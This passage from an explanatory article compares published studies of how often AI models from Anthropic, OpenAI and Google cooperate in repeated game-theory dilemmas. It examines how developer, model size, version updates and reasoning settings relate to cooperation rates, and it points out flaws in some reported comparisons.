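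Affonso tested the four top Claude models only with extended reasoning turned off. Affonso acknowledges that their cooperation in the final round could therefore reflect either a firm preference or a failure to think ahead. Running the same ten rounds with reasoning turned on would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Company, size and version

Affonso names the developer as the best predictor of a model's cooperation. Among the three developers with at least six models in the study, the developer accounts for about 36 percent of the variance in the published rates, well above the 11 percent expected by chance. Most of the variance is still between models from the same company.

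Much of that variance comes from updates. Two lines of small models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions:

| | OpenAI | Google | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.3% | 8.3% | 42.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5% | 28.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 6.3% | 56.8% | −50.5 points |

All six models played in the same group, so different opponents can't explain the reversal. Someone who chose OpenAI's model because it was the more cooperative of the two, then accepted two updates, would have ended up with the much less cooperative one.

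Affonso describes the decline in the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models as a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, a 33-fold drop. The lower figure is for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini, so the comparison mixes size with version. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but by the published rates, defections would not quite double, from about 50 to 94 percent of choices.

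A model's cooperation rate is only somewhat useful for predicting its successor's. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 35.7 percent of its choices, down from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 percent, up from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3. Across the study's nine updates within a product line, the rate changed by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with an average gap of 24 points between two models picked at random from the 25. The exceptions were Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, whose rates each changed by less than 2 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

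An update can also raise a model's score in one game and lower it in another. In GT-HarmBench, GPT-5.1 scored 44 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 55 percent in the stag hunt, while GPT-5.2 scored 59 percent and 31 percent.

Size has a less consistent effect. In Affonso's ranking, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 percent of the time, its Mini version 38.5 percent and its Nano version 15.1 percent. But the full model faced only the fixed programs, and the same correction for opponents changes the three rates to about 37, 34 and 20 percent, so only Nano differs much from the others. In GT-HarmBench's dilemmas, GPT-5 Mini was more cooperative than either GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. Among the open models that Kumar and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size moved play 0.058 closer to the group's best outcome on the scale from 0 to 1.

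All the models in these studies predate the strongest ones of late 2026. Since a single update has often changed a model's cooperation by 20 points or more, the published rankings are a poor guide to which of the newest models cooperates most. A new ranking would need to state each model's exact version, size and reasoning setting, and its users would need to repeat the test after each update.
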